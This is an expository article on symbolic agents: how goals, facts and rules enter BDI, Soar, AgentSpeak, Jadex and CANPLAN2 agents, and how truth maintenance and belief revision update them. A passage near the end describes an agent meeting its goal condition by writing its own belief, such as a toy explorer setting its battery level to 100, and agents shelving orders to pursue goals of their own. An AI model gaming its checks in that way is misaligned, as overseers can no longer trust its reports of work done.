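# Writing Goals and Knowledge into Symbolic Agents, or Extracting Them Automatically

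## What a symbolic agent stores and how it acts

A symbolic agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by applying rules or logical inference to explicit expressions, which are short statements in a formal notation that a person can read. One expression may record that a door is open, and another that a parcel has to reach a certain room. The agent's behavior depends largely on which expressions it stores, so it matters where they come from. A person can write them by hand, even while the agent is running, or a program can derive them from documents, from experience, from watching people act or from a trained model.

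Take a delivery robot in an office building. Its store holds three beliefs, one goal and two plans:

```
Beliefs   at(robot, dock)
          at(parcel7, dock)
          open(corridor)

Goal      delivered(parcel7, room12)

Plan 1    to reach   delivered(X, R)
          when       at(robot, L) & at(X, L) & open(corridor)
          do         pick_up(X); go(corridor, R); put_down(X)

Plan 2    to reach   delivered(X, R)
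          when       at(robot, L) & at(X, L) & not open(corridor)
          do         pick_up(X); go(lift, R); put_down(X)
```

The word before a bracket names a property, a relation or an action, and the words inside name the things it concerns. For example, `at(parcel7, dock)` means "parcel 7 is at the loading dock", and `go(lift, R)` means "travel to R by way of the lift". Names in lower case stand for particular things, while the capitals X, R and L stand for any parcel, any room and any location. Within one plan, each letter refers to the same thing throughout, so `at(robot, L) & at(X, L)` requires the robot and the parcel to be in the same place. The sign `&` means "and", and a semicolon means "and then". In most agent languages, `not open(corridor)` holds whenever the agent can neither find nor derive `open(corridor)` in its store. This doesn't require a record that the corridor is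 shut, so a robot with no information about the corridor takes the lift.

A belief is an expression that the agent treats as true, even if it is false. A goal is an expression that describes a state to reach or maintain, or a task to carry out. A rule specifies what follows from other expressions, or how to respond when certain conditions hold. Our robot has no separate rules yet, but a programmer could add `at(X, L) if carrying(robot, X) & at(robot, L)`, which would let the robot infer that a parcel it is carrying is at the robot's own location. Facts and rules together make up the knowledge base. The plan library holds recipes like Plan 1, each with the goal it serves, the conditions under which it applies and the steps to take. This content has no effect until a fixed program, the reasoning engine, matches the rules, draws conclusions and selects actions. One pass of sensing, updating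 beliefs, choosing an action and carrying it out is called a decision cycle.

### One pass through a BDI agent

BDI agents take their name from beliefs, desires (possible goals) and intentions (goals that the agent is pursuing through a plan). The scheme comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who in the 1980s divided practical reasoning into deciding what to bring about and deciding how. Logicians and programmers worked on the idea separately for some years. In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff tried to connect the formal theories to the running systems. *BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, reduces the BDI engine to a loop of four procedures that the robot can follow.

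The engine starts by collecting events. Suppose the dispatcher has just sent the goal `delivered(parcel7, room12)` and percepts (sensor readings) have also arrived. The door sensor detects an open corridor, and the scanner finds parcel 7 at the dock. The engine then updates its beliefs. Here the readings match the stored beliefs, so nothing changes.

To find its options, the engine next looks for plans whose "to reach" line matches the goal. Both plans match, with X standing for `parcel7` and R for `room12`. The engine then tests each "when" line against the beliefs, with L standing for `dock`. Plan 1 passes and Plan 2 fails, because the store contains `open(corridor)`. Plan 1, with the names filled in, becomes an intention. Finally, the engine executes one action of that intention, `pick_up(parcel7)`, and goes back to the beginning, so it reads the sensors again before the robot sets off.

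If the door sensor had reported a closed corridor, the update would have deleted `open(corridor)` and the same test would have picked Plan 2, with no change to the goal or the plans. If a faulty sensor had reported a closed corridor as open, the robot would have reasoned correctly from a false belief and set off towards a closed door. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, likewise describe beliefs as the agent's view of its surroundings, which may be partial or wrong.

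An intention can grow into a stack of plans. If `go(corridor, room12)` is too large a step to carry out directly, the engine treats it as a subgoal, finds a plan for it and puts that plan on top of the first. The intention persists from one cycle to the next, and Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, credit this persistence with preventing goal drift and endless replanning.

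The literature differs on whether an agent's "options" are goals or plans. In Agiollo and Omicini's account, the agent generates desires from its beliefs and current intentions, then filters them down to a consistent, achievable set. The interpreter of de Silva and colleagues starts at a later stage, when the goal has arrived as an event and only the plan is left to choose. That is closer to how most BDI languages work. The robot's options were two ways of delivering a parcel, and the engine never compared delivery with some other goal.

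### The Soar cycle

Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes intended for any task. The official Soar manual distinguishes the architecture, which all users share, from the Soar program, which is the knowledge someone adds to it. The architecture cannot solve any problem without that knowledge. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) lists robots, computer-game players and participants in large simulations among the agents people have built on Soar.

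Soar keeps the current situation in working memory as triples of an identifier, an attribute and a value. The parcel's position would look like `(p7 ^at dock)`, where `p7` is an internal label for the parcel and the caret marks the attribute. Apart from a few reserved terms, the architecture attaches no meaning to these words. If a programmer replaced `at` with `x1` throughout, the robot would behave exactly as before, so the store is readable only if the programmer chose accurate names.

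Skills sit in a separate long-term memory, as if-then rules. The unit of choice, though, is the operator, an action or a step of reasoning such as "take the corridor". A BDI plan packs into one recipe when to act and what to do. In Soar, separate rules propose an operator, evaluate it and apply it. A cycle runs like this:

1. Input. Soar adds sensor readings, and anything it has retrieved from long-term memory, to working memory.
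2. Elaboration. Every rule that matches fires, in parallel. Some rules draw inferences, some propose operators, and some create preferences, such as "the corridor is better than the lift". If the corridor door closes, the rule that proposed the corridor no longer matches and Soar withdraws the proposal.
3. Selection. When no more rules fire or retract, a fixed decision procedure reads the preferences and selects one operator.
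4. Application. Rules for the selected operator change working memory, and these changes stay after the rules have stopped matching.
5. Output. Soar sends any motor commands to the robot's hardware, and the next cycle begins.

Suppose the corridor and the lift are both available and no rule ranks them. In many BDI languages, the engine would take whichever plan comes first in the program or pick one arbitrarily. Soar instead reaches an impasse. It creates a substate, a nested workspace (older papers write "subgoal") whose goal is to resolve the impasse, and runs the same cycle inside it. There the robot can simulate each route, compare the results and produce the missing preference. Soar then makes the decision in the original state and discards the substate. A programmer who does not care which route the robot takes can avoid the impasse by marking the two operators as equally good, in which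 case Soar picks one at random.

A tie is one of three kinds of impasse. The second arises when no rule proposes an operator, and the third when Soar has selected an operator but lacks the knowledge to apply it. Soar also uses the third kind to break up large tasks. For example, an operator `deliver` with no rules of its own leads to a substate in which other rules propose picking up, travelling and putting down. An impasse is also a convenient point to bring in knowledge from elsewhere. *CogRec* (2025), a recommendation agent built on Soar, consults a large language model when it reaches an impasse. Soar can also compile what happened in a substate into a new rule, so that the same impasse does not recur.

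Experiments with Soar often need a simpler task than controlling a robot. *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the water-jug problem, in which the agent must measure out one litre using a five-litre jug and a three-litre jug. A state is a pair of volumes, starting at (0, 0), and the operators fill a jug, empty it or pour one into the other. Filling the large jug leads to (5, 0). A short solution fills the small jug, pours it into the large one, fills the small one again and pours until the large jug is full, which leaves one litre in the small jug.

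A Soar agent's goals and reasons for acting are not always explicit. The goal might not exist as an expression. In the Soar manual's example of a program that stacks three blocks into a tower, a single rule detects the finished tower and halts the program. Nothing in working memory describes the tower in advance, so anyone who wants a different tower has to edit the rule. A programmer can instead put a description of the goal into working memory and write general rules that compare the blocks with it, though according to the manual some goals are hard to express this way. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, describes a "wall" between an agent's data and the metadata that the architecture keeps about them, such as how recently and how often the agent has used an item. These numbers influence what the agent retrieves from memory, but its rules cannot test or directly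 change them.

### Telling and learning

Content enters the store in two ways. In explicit loading, a person or program writes a chosen goal, fact or rule directly into the store, as the dispatcher did. In automatic extraction, a system derives goals, facts or rules from text, experience, behaviour or a trained model.

Loading is almost as old as the field. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958) proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people could improve by making statements to it, even if they knew little about its inner workings. In the paper's worked example, a man at his desk at home needs to get to the airport. Sixteen premises state the goal, `want(at(I, airport))`, and describe where things are, when one can walk or drive, and what follows from going somewhere. From these the program would deduce that the man can get to the airport by walking to the car and then driving.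 It would finally deduce `do(go(desk, car, walking))`, and deducing that sentence would start the walk. McCarthy expected fourteen of the premises to be in memory already, as part of the program's general competence in getting around. The particular problem supplied only the goal and the man's present location.

He preferred statements to commands because a statement combines with what the program already holds, depends much less on the order in which it arrives, and requires its author to know less about the current state of the system. A sequence of commands runs faster, since somebody has already laid out the procedure, but statements make it easier to add information later. For example, telling the delivery robot that the corridor is closed changes its route without anyone having to work out which line of code to alter.

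McCarthy contrasted this with the learning programs of his day. Samuel's checkers program adjusted the weights it gave to various factors in a position, and it remembered earlier games so that it could deviate from play that had lost. The programmer had anticipated both kinds of improvement. McCarthy thought no existing or proposed scheme could discover something as abstract as the principle of the opposition in checkers. He concluded that a program able to learn something "must first be capable of being told it", and he postponed work on learning until programs could be told things. His conclusion no longer holds in general, since neural networks now learn a great deal that nobody could tell them in sentences. It is still sound advice for symbolic agents, because the engine can use a learned rule only if some notation can express it, and a person could type in a rule using the same notation.

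The Advice Taker was a design that McCarthy had not started programming. He left partly open how the machine would pick the right premises from everything it stored. He said that a list of "standing orders", which steered the search, would change only in major revisions of the program, so advice would not alter it.

### Author, format and changeability

The contrast between telling and learning tends to merge three separate questions: who wrote the content, whether the agent stores it as symbols, and whether it can change while the agent runs. Many real cases don't fit a division into hand-written, symbolic, rigid programs and learned, numerical, adaptive ones. The rule that Soar compiles from an impasse is symbolic but has no human author, and Soar adds it mid-run. The inference rules in a BDI agent are symbolic and hand-written, and according to de Silva and colleagues they usually stay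 fixed, whatever the percepts or messages, while the agent's beliefs change all the time. If an office worker types "take parcel 7 to room 12" to a robot that a neural network controls, a person wrote the goal but the network processes it as numbers.

Content can also change format. Fan and Lan describe how CLARION, an architecture that pairs explicit rules with trained skills, can extract rules from skills and train skills from rules. A single Soar rule can combine explicit and trained content. Each rule that Soar uses to learn from reward has a readable condition that specifies the situation and the operator, and a number that Soar tunes with experience.

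Authorship has to be settled expression by expression. In the system that Yuan and colleagues built, a person describes a problem in ordinary English and a language model writes the Soar rules for it. The person chose the goal, and the model wrote the rules. For the delivery robot, the combinations look like this:

| Author | Goal | Background knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A dispatcher writes `delivered(parcel7, room12)`. | A programmer writes Plan 1 and Plan 2. |
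| System | A program observes a clerk carrying the post to room 12 every morning and writes `delivered(post, room12)`. | A Soar version of the robot resolves a tie between corridor and lift, and adds a rule that prefers the corridor. |

A false belief or a bad plan usually leads to a visible failure, such as the robot ending up in front of a closed door. A mistaken goal is harder to notice because every step toward it can succeed. If the clerk was only covering for a sick colleague, the robot may keep delivering the post to the wrong room without a single failed action. De Silva and colleagues report that most BDI languages don't support deliberating about whether to adopt a goal, including one the agent has generated itself. Unless a programmer adds such a check, the engine will treat the inferred goal exactly as it treats the dispatcher's.

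## Giving a goal to a running agent

When a dispatcher orders parcel 7 to room 12, the engine has to turn one expression into a series of movements. AgentSpeak, a BDI language that Anand Rao introduced in 1996, illustrates this well because its engine is precisely defined. Rao distilled the language from the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), a 1987 design that many later BDI systems follow. Jason is an interpreter for an extended version of AgentSpeak. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) describes the engine as a set of rules, each of which turns one complete state of the agent into the next.

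In AgentSpeak, an exclamation mark turns an expression into a goal to achieve, and a plus sign marks something new, whether a goal or a belief. Plan 1 looks like this, with the journey now a subgoal that has a plan of its own:

```
Plan 1   +!delivered(X, R) : at(robot, L) & at(X, L) & open(corridor)
             <- pick_up(X); !go(corridor, R); put_down(X).

Plan 3   +!go(corridor, R) : open(corridor)
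             <- drive(corridor); enter(R).
```

The triggering event comes before the colon, the context comes between the colon and the arrow, and the steps come after the arrow. The context serves the same purpose as the earlier "when" line.

### One order, five cycles

The engine begins each cycle by checking its inbox. It takes out the dispatcher's message and adds `+!delivered(parcel7, room12)` to a set of waiting events. It then picks an event and matches plans against it as before. In AgentSpeak's terms, Plans 1 and 2 are both relevant because their triggers fit the event, but only Plan 1 is applicable because the corridor is open. The engine copies Plan 1, fills in the names and stores the copy as a new intention. It then executes `pick_up(parcel7)`, still in the first cycle.

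The next step is a goal, so in the second cycle the engine creates the event `+!go(corridor, room12)` and moves the delivery into it. The delivery waits there because the engine only runs what is in the set of intentions. In the third cycle the engine finds Plan 3, puts it on top of the delivery, returns the stack to the set of intentions and executes `drive(corridor)`. In the fourth cycle it executes `enter(room12)`. Plan 3 now has no steps left, so the engine removes it together with the subgoal it served. In the fifth cycle the engine executes `put_down(parcel7)`, the last step of Plan 1, and deletes the intention.

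If each action finishes within its cycle, the store changes as follows:

| | Before the message | After cycle 2 | After cycle 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | `at(robot, dock)`, `at(parcel7, dock)`, `open(corridor)` | `at(robot, dock)`, `carrying(robot, parcel7)`, `open(corridor)` | `at(robot, room12)`, `at(parcel7, room12)`, `open(corridor)` |
| Events | none | `+!go(corridor, room12)`, with the delivery inside it | none |
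| Intentions | none | none | none |
| Plans | 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |

After cycle 2, someone who inspected only the intentions would think the robot had nothing to do. After cycle 5, the store holds no trace of the order. The engine also never tested whether `delivered(parcel7, room12)` was true. An achievement goal describes a state of the world, but an AgentSpeak agent pursues it by running a plan, and the engine treats the goal as achieved when the plan finishes.

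If an action fails, Jason raises the event `-!delivered(parcel7, room12)`. A programmer can write a plan for that event, perhaps one that returns the parcel to the dock and notifies the dispatcher. Vieira and colleagues mention this mechanism but leave it out of their rules.

The engine chooses which event to handle, which applicable plan to use and which intention to advance. The programmer writes a function for each choice, and these functions do not normally change while the agent runs. The dispatcher can therefore add a goal, but cannot make it urgent unless the programmer has provided for urgency.

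### Requests from other agents

The dispatcher may also be a program. Agents in this tradition exchange messages that carry a performative, a label for the sender's intent. The sender uses `tell` to offer a belief, `achieve` to ask the receiver to adopt a goal, `unachieve` to ask it to drop one, and `tell-how` to supply a plan. In Vieira and colleagues' example, a robot piloting a helicopter sees a fire spreading south and tells the commander on the ground. The new belief triggers one of the commander's plans, which sends an `achieve` message to the firefighting robot nearest the south side to take up a post there.

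Before the engine acts on a message, it runs a test, supplied by the agent's designer, that checks whether the sender, performative and content are acceptable. The test could let the dispatcher assign deliveries but not the coffee machine. If a message fails, the engine deletes it without replying. If a request passes, it becomes an event like any other, and the agent's plans determine what happens next. The receiver's plan for `+!delivered(X, R)` might only send back a refusal. Vieira and colleagues conclude that an agent can accept requests without losing its autonomy, though in practice whoever wrote its plans decides how it responds.

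When a `tell` message arrives, the engine labels the new belief with the sender's name. A plan can then require that two witnesses reported something, or that the robot perceived it directly. The published rule for `achieve` adds no such label to the goal, although the notation allows one. After processing the message, an engine that followed this rule exactly would be unable to determine whether the dispatcher or someone else had ordered the delivery.

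### Passing events and stored goals

In PRS and AgentSpeak, a goal lasts only as long as the engine is running plans for it. Braubach and Pokahr, in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, call such goals volatile events and argue that they poorly match what people ordinarily mean by a goal. A person, for example, can want something for months without being able to do anything about it.

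They implemented their alternative in Jadex, an agent system that stores each goal as an object in a goalbase. According to the Jadex user guide, a newly adopted goal is first an option. A deliberation mechanism, which can differ between applications, decides which options become active, and the engine looks for plans only for active goals. If a goal makes sense only under certain conditions, the engine suspends it while those conditions don't hold. The goals in the goalbase may contradict one another. For example, a robot that can carry one parcel at a time could store ten orders, with one active and nine as options.

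Jadex has four types of goal:

| Type | What it specifies | Example in the user guide | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perform | An activity, with no particular result | A robot wanders around looking for waste | Patrol the corridors |
| Achieve | A state to reach, by any plan that works | A game player obtains resources by trading or searching | Get parcel 7 to room 12 |
| Query | Information to obtain | A cleaning robot locates the nearest waste bin | Find out where the recipient sits |
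| Maintain | A state to preserve | Keep a reactor below a certain temperature | Keep the battery above 20% |

For a query goal, the engine checks the beliefs first and runs a plan only if the answer is missing. A maintain goal stays idle until its condition fails. The engine then runs plans until the condition holds again, and the goal returns to idle. An achieve goal with a target condition succeeds as soon as that condition becomes true. If the goal is to get a parcel upstairs, for example, it succeeds even if a colleague carries the parcel up. Without a target condition, an achieve goal succeeds when a plan finishes, which is close to AgentSpeak's standard.

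Braubach and Pokahr added a setting that keeps a goal active when no plan is available. They demonstrate it with agents that trade books. A buyer's goal contains the title, a starting price, a maximum price and a deadline. The buyer opens a new round of negotiation every ten seconds and raises its offer steadily towards the maximum as the deadline approaches. The goal ends when the purchase goes through or the deadline passes. The seller's goal has no plans. The seller answers buyers who contact it, and its goal succeeds when a negotiation produces a sale. Keeping a goal active is useful even when the agent cannot act on it, because the goal stops the agent from pursuing less important goals that conflict with it.

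### The thirsty agent

A stored goal needs a rule for when to give up. CAN, another BDI language, writes the rule into the goal itself:

`Goal(success condition, plan, failure condition)`

For the robot this might be `Goal(at(parcel7, room12), !deliver(parcel7, room12), cancelled(parcel7))`. If the success condition follows from the agent's beliefs, the goal succeeds and the engine abandons the remaining steps. If the failure condition follows, the goal fails. If the plan finishes or gets stuck while neither condition holds, the engine starts again with the original set of plans. A plan that leaves the parcel in the wrong room therefore no longer counts as a success, provided the robot believes the parcel is there.

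*Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) shows that this kind of persistence can go too far. In its example, an agent who wants to quench her thirst adopts the subgoal of buying a can of soda and goes to a shop. The soda has sold out, but the shop has bottled water, which a sensible agent would buy. An AgentSpeak agent may instead drop the whole goal and stay thirsty, because the current intention cannot continue. A CAN agent may wait in the shop indefinitely for a delivery of soda, because she has neither bought a can nor met the failure condition.

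The two languages make opposite errors because neither adequately represents the fact that the agent wants soda only to quench her thirst. An agent committed to a main goal has a reason to keep looking for ways to achieve it, but she should stay committed to a subgoal only while it is a good way of serving the main goal.

Sardina and Padgham's revised language, CANPLAN2, changes two rules. When the attempt to buy soda gets stuck, the engine restarts the subgoal only if one of its plans can run now. None can when the shop has no soda, so the subgoal is blocked but has not failed. The engine then checks whether the main goal, one level up, has another plan that can start. If so, it drops the soda subgoal and runs that plan, in this case buying water. If the shop has no water either, the agent keeps her current plan and waits, since dropping it would gain her nothing. The engine searches for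 alternatives from the bottom up, trying other ways of buying soda before other ways of quenching thirst.

Researchers classify agents by how firmly they hold on to goals. A blindly committed agent drops a goal only when it achieves it, a single-minded agent also drops a goal it believes is impossible, and an open-minded agent also drops a goal when the reason for it is gone. Sardina and Padgham call their own scheme "flexible single-minded", and they prove that a CANPLAN2 agent doesn't keep pursuing a goal once it believes the goal's success or failure condition is true. The flexibility applies only to subgoals, because the stack records what each subgoal is for but has no such record for a top-level goal.

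### Goals about the whole journey

So far, each goal has described a single state. Often the sender also cares about what happens on the way. A dispatcher may want parcel 7 in room 12 without the robot entering the lift, which the caretaker has reserved for the morning. Yao, Alechina and Logan, in *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (2024), let people add such goals while the agent runs, using three operators on the sequence of states that the agent passes through:

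- `F p` is true if `p` holds now or in some later state.
- `G q` is true if `q` holds now and in every later state.
- `q U p` is true if `p` holds now or in some later state and `q` holds in every state before that one.

The dispatcher's order becomes `not in(lift) U at(parcel7, room12)`. The operators can nest, so `F(sampled & F at_base)` requires a rover to take a sample and, at that point or later, to be at its base. A condition such as `not in(lift)` restricts which plans the engine chooses and when it runs them, but has no plan of its own. The programmer therefore does not have to write a separate plan for every combination of restrictions. However, if every stored route to room 12 uses the lift, the robot has no plan it can use to get there.

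To track progress, the engine converts each goal into a reward machine, a small diagram of stages in which observed events move the goal from one stage to the next. Reaching the final stage earns a reward, and breaking a restriction brings a penalty. The engine chooses its next step by Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many random continuations of all its intentions, adds up the rewards in each and takes the step that leads to the best total. PRS also had goals that required a condition to hold throughout, but its programmers had to write the code to handle interactions between intentions.

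Yao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Mars rover in a 21-by-21 grid with ten holes. The battery held 50 units, and every action except recharging used one unit. The rover had to carry out between 8 and 15 soil experiments, return to base, recharge once and avoid both the holes and an empty battery. Over 50 runs for each number of experiments, it completed all of them when there were 11 or fewer, and an average of 14.5 (about 97%) when there were 15. Some of the random maps may have had no complete solution. Falling into a hole or running out of power carried an infinite penalty, so the finite averages imply that neither happened in any run. With 15 experiments, choosing the next plan took about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

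These results are encouraging for this kind of task, but the task was easy in some respects. Actions always had their expected effects, and each run had a fixed set of goals. The experiment also did not include a rival method. It tested how well the engine handles many goals at once, but not what happens when a new goal is added during a run.

### Reactions that belong to a goal

Programmers often give an agent behaviour without stating its goal. A typical BDI program has a plan that sends the robot to its charger whenever the belief `battery(low)` appears, but it doesn't state the goal of keeping the battery charged. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) proposes that every plan should serve an explicit goal, and that reactions should sit inside the plans they belong to.

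In their design, a plan can contain subplans, reactive rules and a goal condition that ends it early, in addition to its ordinary steps. A rule such as "if the corridor closes, turn back and take the lift" would be part of the delivery plan and apply only during a delivery. When a belief changes, the engine passes the change to every current intention, and each intention with a suitable rule responds according to that rule. At the start of each cycle, the engine also checks for goals whose condition has become true. It starts at the bottom of each stack, because removing a goal there removes everything above it.

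Bordini and colleagues added the design to Jason and to ASTRA, a related language, and tested both on an auction-like protocol in which one agent invites bids from others. The Jason version had eleven bidders, and bidding ended when all had answered or four seconds had passed. Both extended versions ran faster than the originals. One reason was that the original Jason agent kept checking its plans for incoming bids while still sending invitations. The researchers caution that the gain may be specific to this application. They consider it more important that the agent can now identify which goal a reaction serves.

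Putting rules inside a plan also prevents other programs that build on the plan from overriding them, because the engine searches those rules before it looks elsewhere in the library. Those programs can still replace any rule that the programmer leaves outside the plan.

### How explicit goals go wrong

Suppose the dispatcher asks the robot to water a plant, but the robot's library has no plan for this. Under the basic AgentSpeak rules, the engine accepts the message, finds no relevant plan and discards the event without replying, so the dispatcher may assume that the robot is on its way. In Jason, the programmer can handle the failure event and send a reply. A CANPLAN2 agent doesn't adopt a stored goal if it has no relevant plan, while a Jadex agent can hold the goal until a plan becomes available. Ancona and colleagues suggested in 2004 that the agent could ask other agents for a suitable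 plan. A plan that always applies but never works is harder to deal with. CANPLAN2 treats an applicable plan as a reason to expect success, and Sardina and Padgham acknowledge that an agent may keep retrying such a plan for too long.

Goals can also conflict. Yao and colleagues describe a rover that has to do an experiment at A and recharge at B, with enough power to reach either place but not to go on from A to B. It can achieve both goals only if it recharges first. In many BDI languages, including Jason, the programmer has to foresee this and write code that orders the goals. CANPLAN2 adopts new goals without checking for conflicts. Sardina and Padgham suggest adding a check, for example for whether one goal logically implies that the other is false. That check would not help the rover, because "experiment done" and "battery full" are logically compatible, and the conflict comes from the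 distance and the battery. Yao and colleagues simulate the consequences, which can detect this kind of conflict. Their engine maximises total reward, so when it cannot achieve every goal, the rewards assigned to the goals determine which one it gives up.

A persistent goal can remain after the reason for it has gone. The book buyers avoid this with an explicit condition that drops the goal once the deadline has passed, and the failure condition in CAN can do the same. Both work only if someone anticipated the relevant circumstance. If the recipient of parcel 7 has left the company and nobody wrote a condition for that, the robot will still deliver the parcel to that person's desk. Subgoals are safer because the engine removes them when the goal above them ends, but someone has to notice and withdraw an obsolete top-level goal if no condition covers the case.

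The most awkward failure occurs when the stored condition becomes true but the sender still doesn't have what they wanted. This can happen because the condition is too weak. By the definition above, a rover that starts with a full battery satisfies `F battery_full` before it moves, even if the sender meant it to recharge at some point. Yao and colleagues' experiment used a reward machine that gives a reward only when the rover reaches the base and the battery then becomes full, so starting with a full battery was not enough to earn it.

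Another cause is that the engine tests the condition against the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. In the algorithm of Bordini and colleagues, the agent deletes any belief that its sensors no longer report. If a cleaning robot has the goal condition `not dirty(room)` and its camera breaks, the engine deletes `dirty(room)`, finds the condition satisfied and drops the goal. A plan can also write the belief directly. The documentation of JaKtA, a framework similar to Jason, includes a toy explorer that "charges" by setting its own `batteryLevel` to 100. This is harmless in a demonstration of syntax, but on a real robot, a maintain goal that tested this belief would be satisfied even when the battery was flat.

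It helps to choose a condition closer to the result the sender wants, and to require evidence that the agent's own plans cannot produce without doing the work. For parcel 7, a signature from the recipient would be better than a scan at the door of room 12. Checking the condition more often doesn't help, because the features that make CANPLAN2 and Jadex efficient, such as dropping a goal as soon as its condition holds, also make them quick to abandon an unfinished task.

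### Agents that revise their own goals

In the first three failures, the goal no longer suits the situation and the agent cannot replace it. Research on goal reasoning tries to give agents a way to do so. In *Goal Reasoning*, a collection of workshop papers, Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila (2013) used the term for an agent's ability to form, select and manage its own objectives, in contrast to agents whose goals are set by people. They argued that nobody can specify in advance the right goal for every state that might arise in a complex environment. They also noted that the field had not yet produced a mature application.

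One paper in the collection, by Bobrow, Brinn, Burstein and Laddaga, describes a simulated car that follows a route through city streets. The car predicts how it will move at each moment and compares the prediction with what it observes. When it begins a turn on a patch of ice, it loses traction. If the comparison is switched off, the driver program turns the wheel further and the car crashes into a building on the corner. With the comparison on, the mismatch causes the program to suspend the goal of following the route and pursue two background goals, regaining control and avoiding a crash. The car steers in the direction of the slide, brakes, misses its turn and stops safely beyond the ice. It then returns to its original goal and plans a new route. It also records ice as a hazard, so it drives around the next patch. The paper demonstrates the idea on a few simulated scenes and does not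 measure how often the method works.

An agent of this kind can respond to the first three failures. If no plan fits, it can choose a goal for which it does have a plan. If two goals conflict, it can postpone one. If a goal has lost its purpose, the agent can drop it, as long as it represents what the purpose was. It has no special protection against the fourth, because a robot that wrongly believes it has delivered the parcel has no reason to reconsider.

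The drawback is that an order is no longer binding. The dispatcher's goal becomes one candidate among several, and the agent may shelve it for its own reasons. How much control this gives up depends on where the new goals come from. The designers of the simulated car wrote its safety goals themselves, so it could only switch to an objective they had approved. Sardina and Padgham similarly give CANPLAN2 a library of rules, each of which pairs a condition with a goal to consider. One rule lets an idle robot adopt the goal of cleaning when it believes the room is dirty. Anyone who reads the library can see every goal the agent might adopt by this route. There is no such list to review if an agent can formulate goals that nobody wrote down. Yet Aha and colleagues consider goal reasoning most useful in situations where nobody could have written the list beforehand.

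## Writing facts and rules into a running knowledge base

A new goal gives the agent something to do, but a new fact or rule can change what it believes about many other things, including conclusions it reached hours ago. When the caretaker tells the delivery robot that the corridor is closed, the robot can easily store the statement. But it may already have concluded that room 12 is a quick trip and that parcel 7 will arrive on time, and it no longer has good reason to believe either.

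An engine that handles additions properly first checks the form of the expression, confirming that `closed` is in the agent's vocabulary, that it takes one name, and that the name stands for a passage and not a parcel. It then looks for conflicts with what the store already contains and resolves any it finds. Next, it matches its rules against the new expression and adds the conclusions that follow. Last, it withdraws every conclusion that depended on something it has had to give up.

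BDI interpreters in the AgentSpeak family typically store only beliefs that come from sensors, messages and plans, and rerun their inference rules whenever they test a plan's context. Because they don't store inferred beliefs, none can go out of date, but the engine repeats a lot of work. Soar stores its inferences but removes them when the rule that produced them stops matching. An engine that stores conclusions for longer needs to record the justification for each one.

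### Recording the reasons

A truth maintenance system is a component that keeps, alongside each stored conclusion, a note of the expressions it came from. Jon Doyle built an influential early one at MIT in the late 1970s. The name is misleading, because the component tracks reasons and not truth. For the delivery robot, its notes might form this small graph:

```
reading(door, open)                --J1-->  open(corridor)
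message(caretaker, open)           --J2-->  open(corridor)
open(corridor)                     --J3-->  quick(room12)
quick(room12) & at(parcel7, dock)  --J4-->  on_time(parcel7)
```

Each arrow is a justification, a record that the agent used a rule to derive the expression on the right from those on the left. No arrow leads to the door reading, the caretaker's message or the parcel's position. These are premises, which the agent holds because a sensor or a person supplied them.

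Suppose the door sensor loses power and its reading disappears. J1 fails, but J2 still supports `open(corridor)`, so the engine changes nothing else. Then the caretaker takes back the message, which leaves `open(corridor)` without support. The engine removes it, then follows J3 to remove `quick(room12)` and J4 to remove `on_time(parcel7)`. The parcel's position stays. If the caretaker repeats the message an hour later, the engine can restore all three conclusions by following the same arrows, without matching the rules again.

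Truth maintenance systems keep a conclusion only if they can trace it back to premises without circular reasoning. For example, a programmer could add the rule `open(corridor) if quick(room12)` because no other way to room 12 is quick. If another rule already concludes that the trip is quick because the corridor is open, the two conclusions now support each other. An engine that kept any conclusion with at least one reason would keep both even after the last premise was removed.

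Rules with exceptions make the knowledge base harder to update. Suppose J1 comes from the rule that a reading of "open" means an open corridor unless the sensor is faulty. Adding `faulty(door_sensor)` then removes a conclusion, and withdrawing it restores that conclusion. In ordinary logic, adding premises never removes conclusions, a property called monotonicity. Reasoning with exceptions lacks this property, so the agent's engine has to check for conclusions to withdraw after an addition and for conclusions to add after a withdrawal.

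The graph also helps with contradictions. If a visitor reports that the corridor is closed while the sensor still reads "open", the engine can follow the arrows back from the contradiction to the reading, the visitor's report and the rules in between. At least one of these must be removed, but the graph gives no basis for choosing which.

### Giving up as little as possible

The theory of belief revision is about that choice. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out conditions that any reasonable change of belief should meet. An agent that accepts a new statement should then believe it, and its beliefs should not contradict one another. If the statement fits with its existing beliefs, the agent should add it without dropping any. If it doesn't fit, the agent should drop only the beliefs it must.

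Usually, more than one revision meets these conditions. Suppose the robot believes that the corridor is open, and has a rule that room 12 is a quick trip whenever the corridor is open. If the trip then takes twenty minutes, the robot can drop either the belief or the rule. Either change removes the contradiction without giving up more than necessary. The theory therefore needs a ranking of how firmly the agent holds each belief. A programmer might rank sensor readings below rules about the building, and the caretaker's messages above both. Logic does not supply this ranking, and a bad one will consistently lead the agent to keep the wrong belief.

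Economy, or giving up as few beliefs as possible, also conflicts with truth maintenance. In the 1985 theory, it makes no difference whether the agent was told something or inferred it. If the robot gives up `open(corridor)`, it may still keep `quick(room12)`, which it inferred from that fact, because nothing contradicts it. A truth maintenance system deletes `quick(room12)` because the reason for it is gone. Deleting it is usually safer for a robot. People often keep beliefs after losing the reasons for them, and probably have to. Someone who has forgotten where she learned that Lima is the capital of Peru would be unwise to stop believing it.

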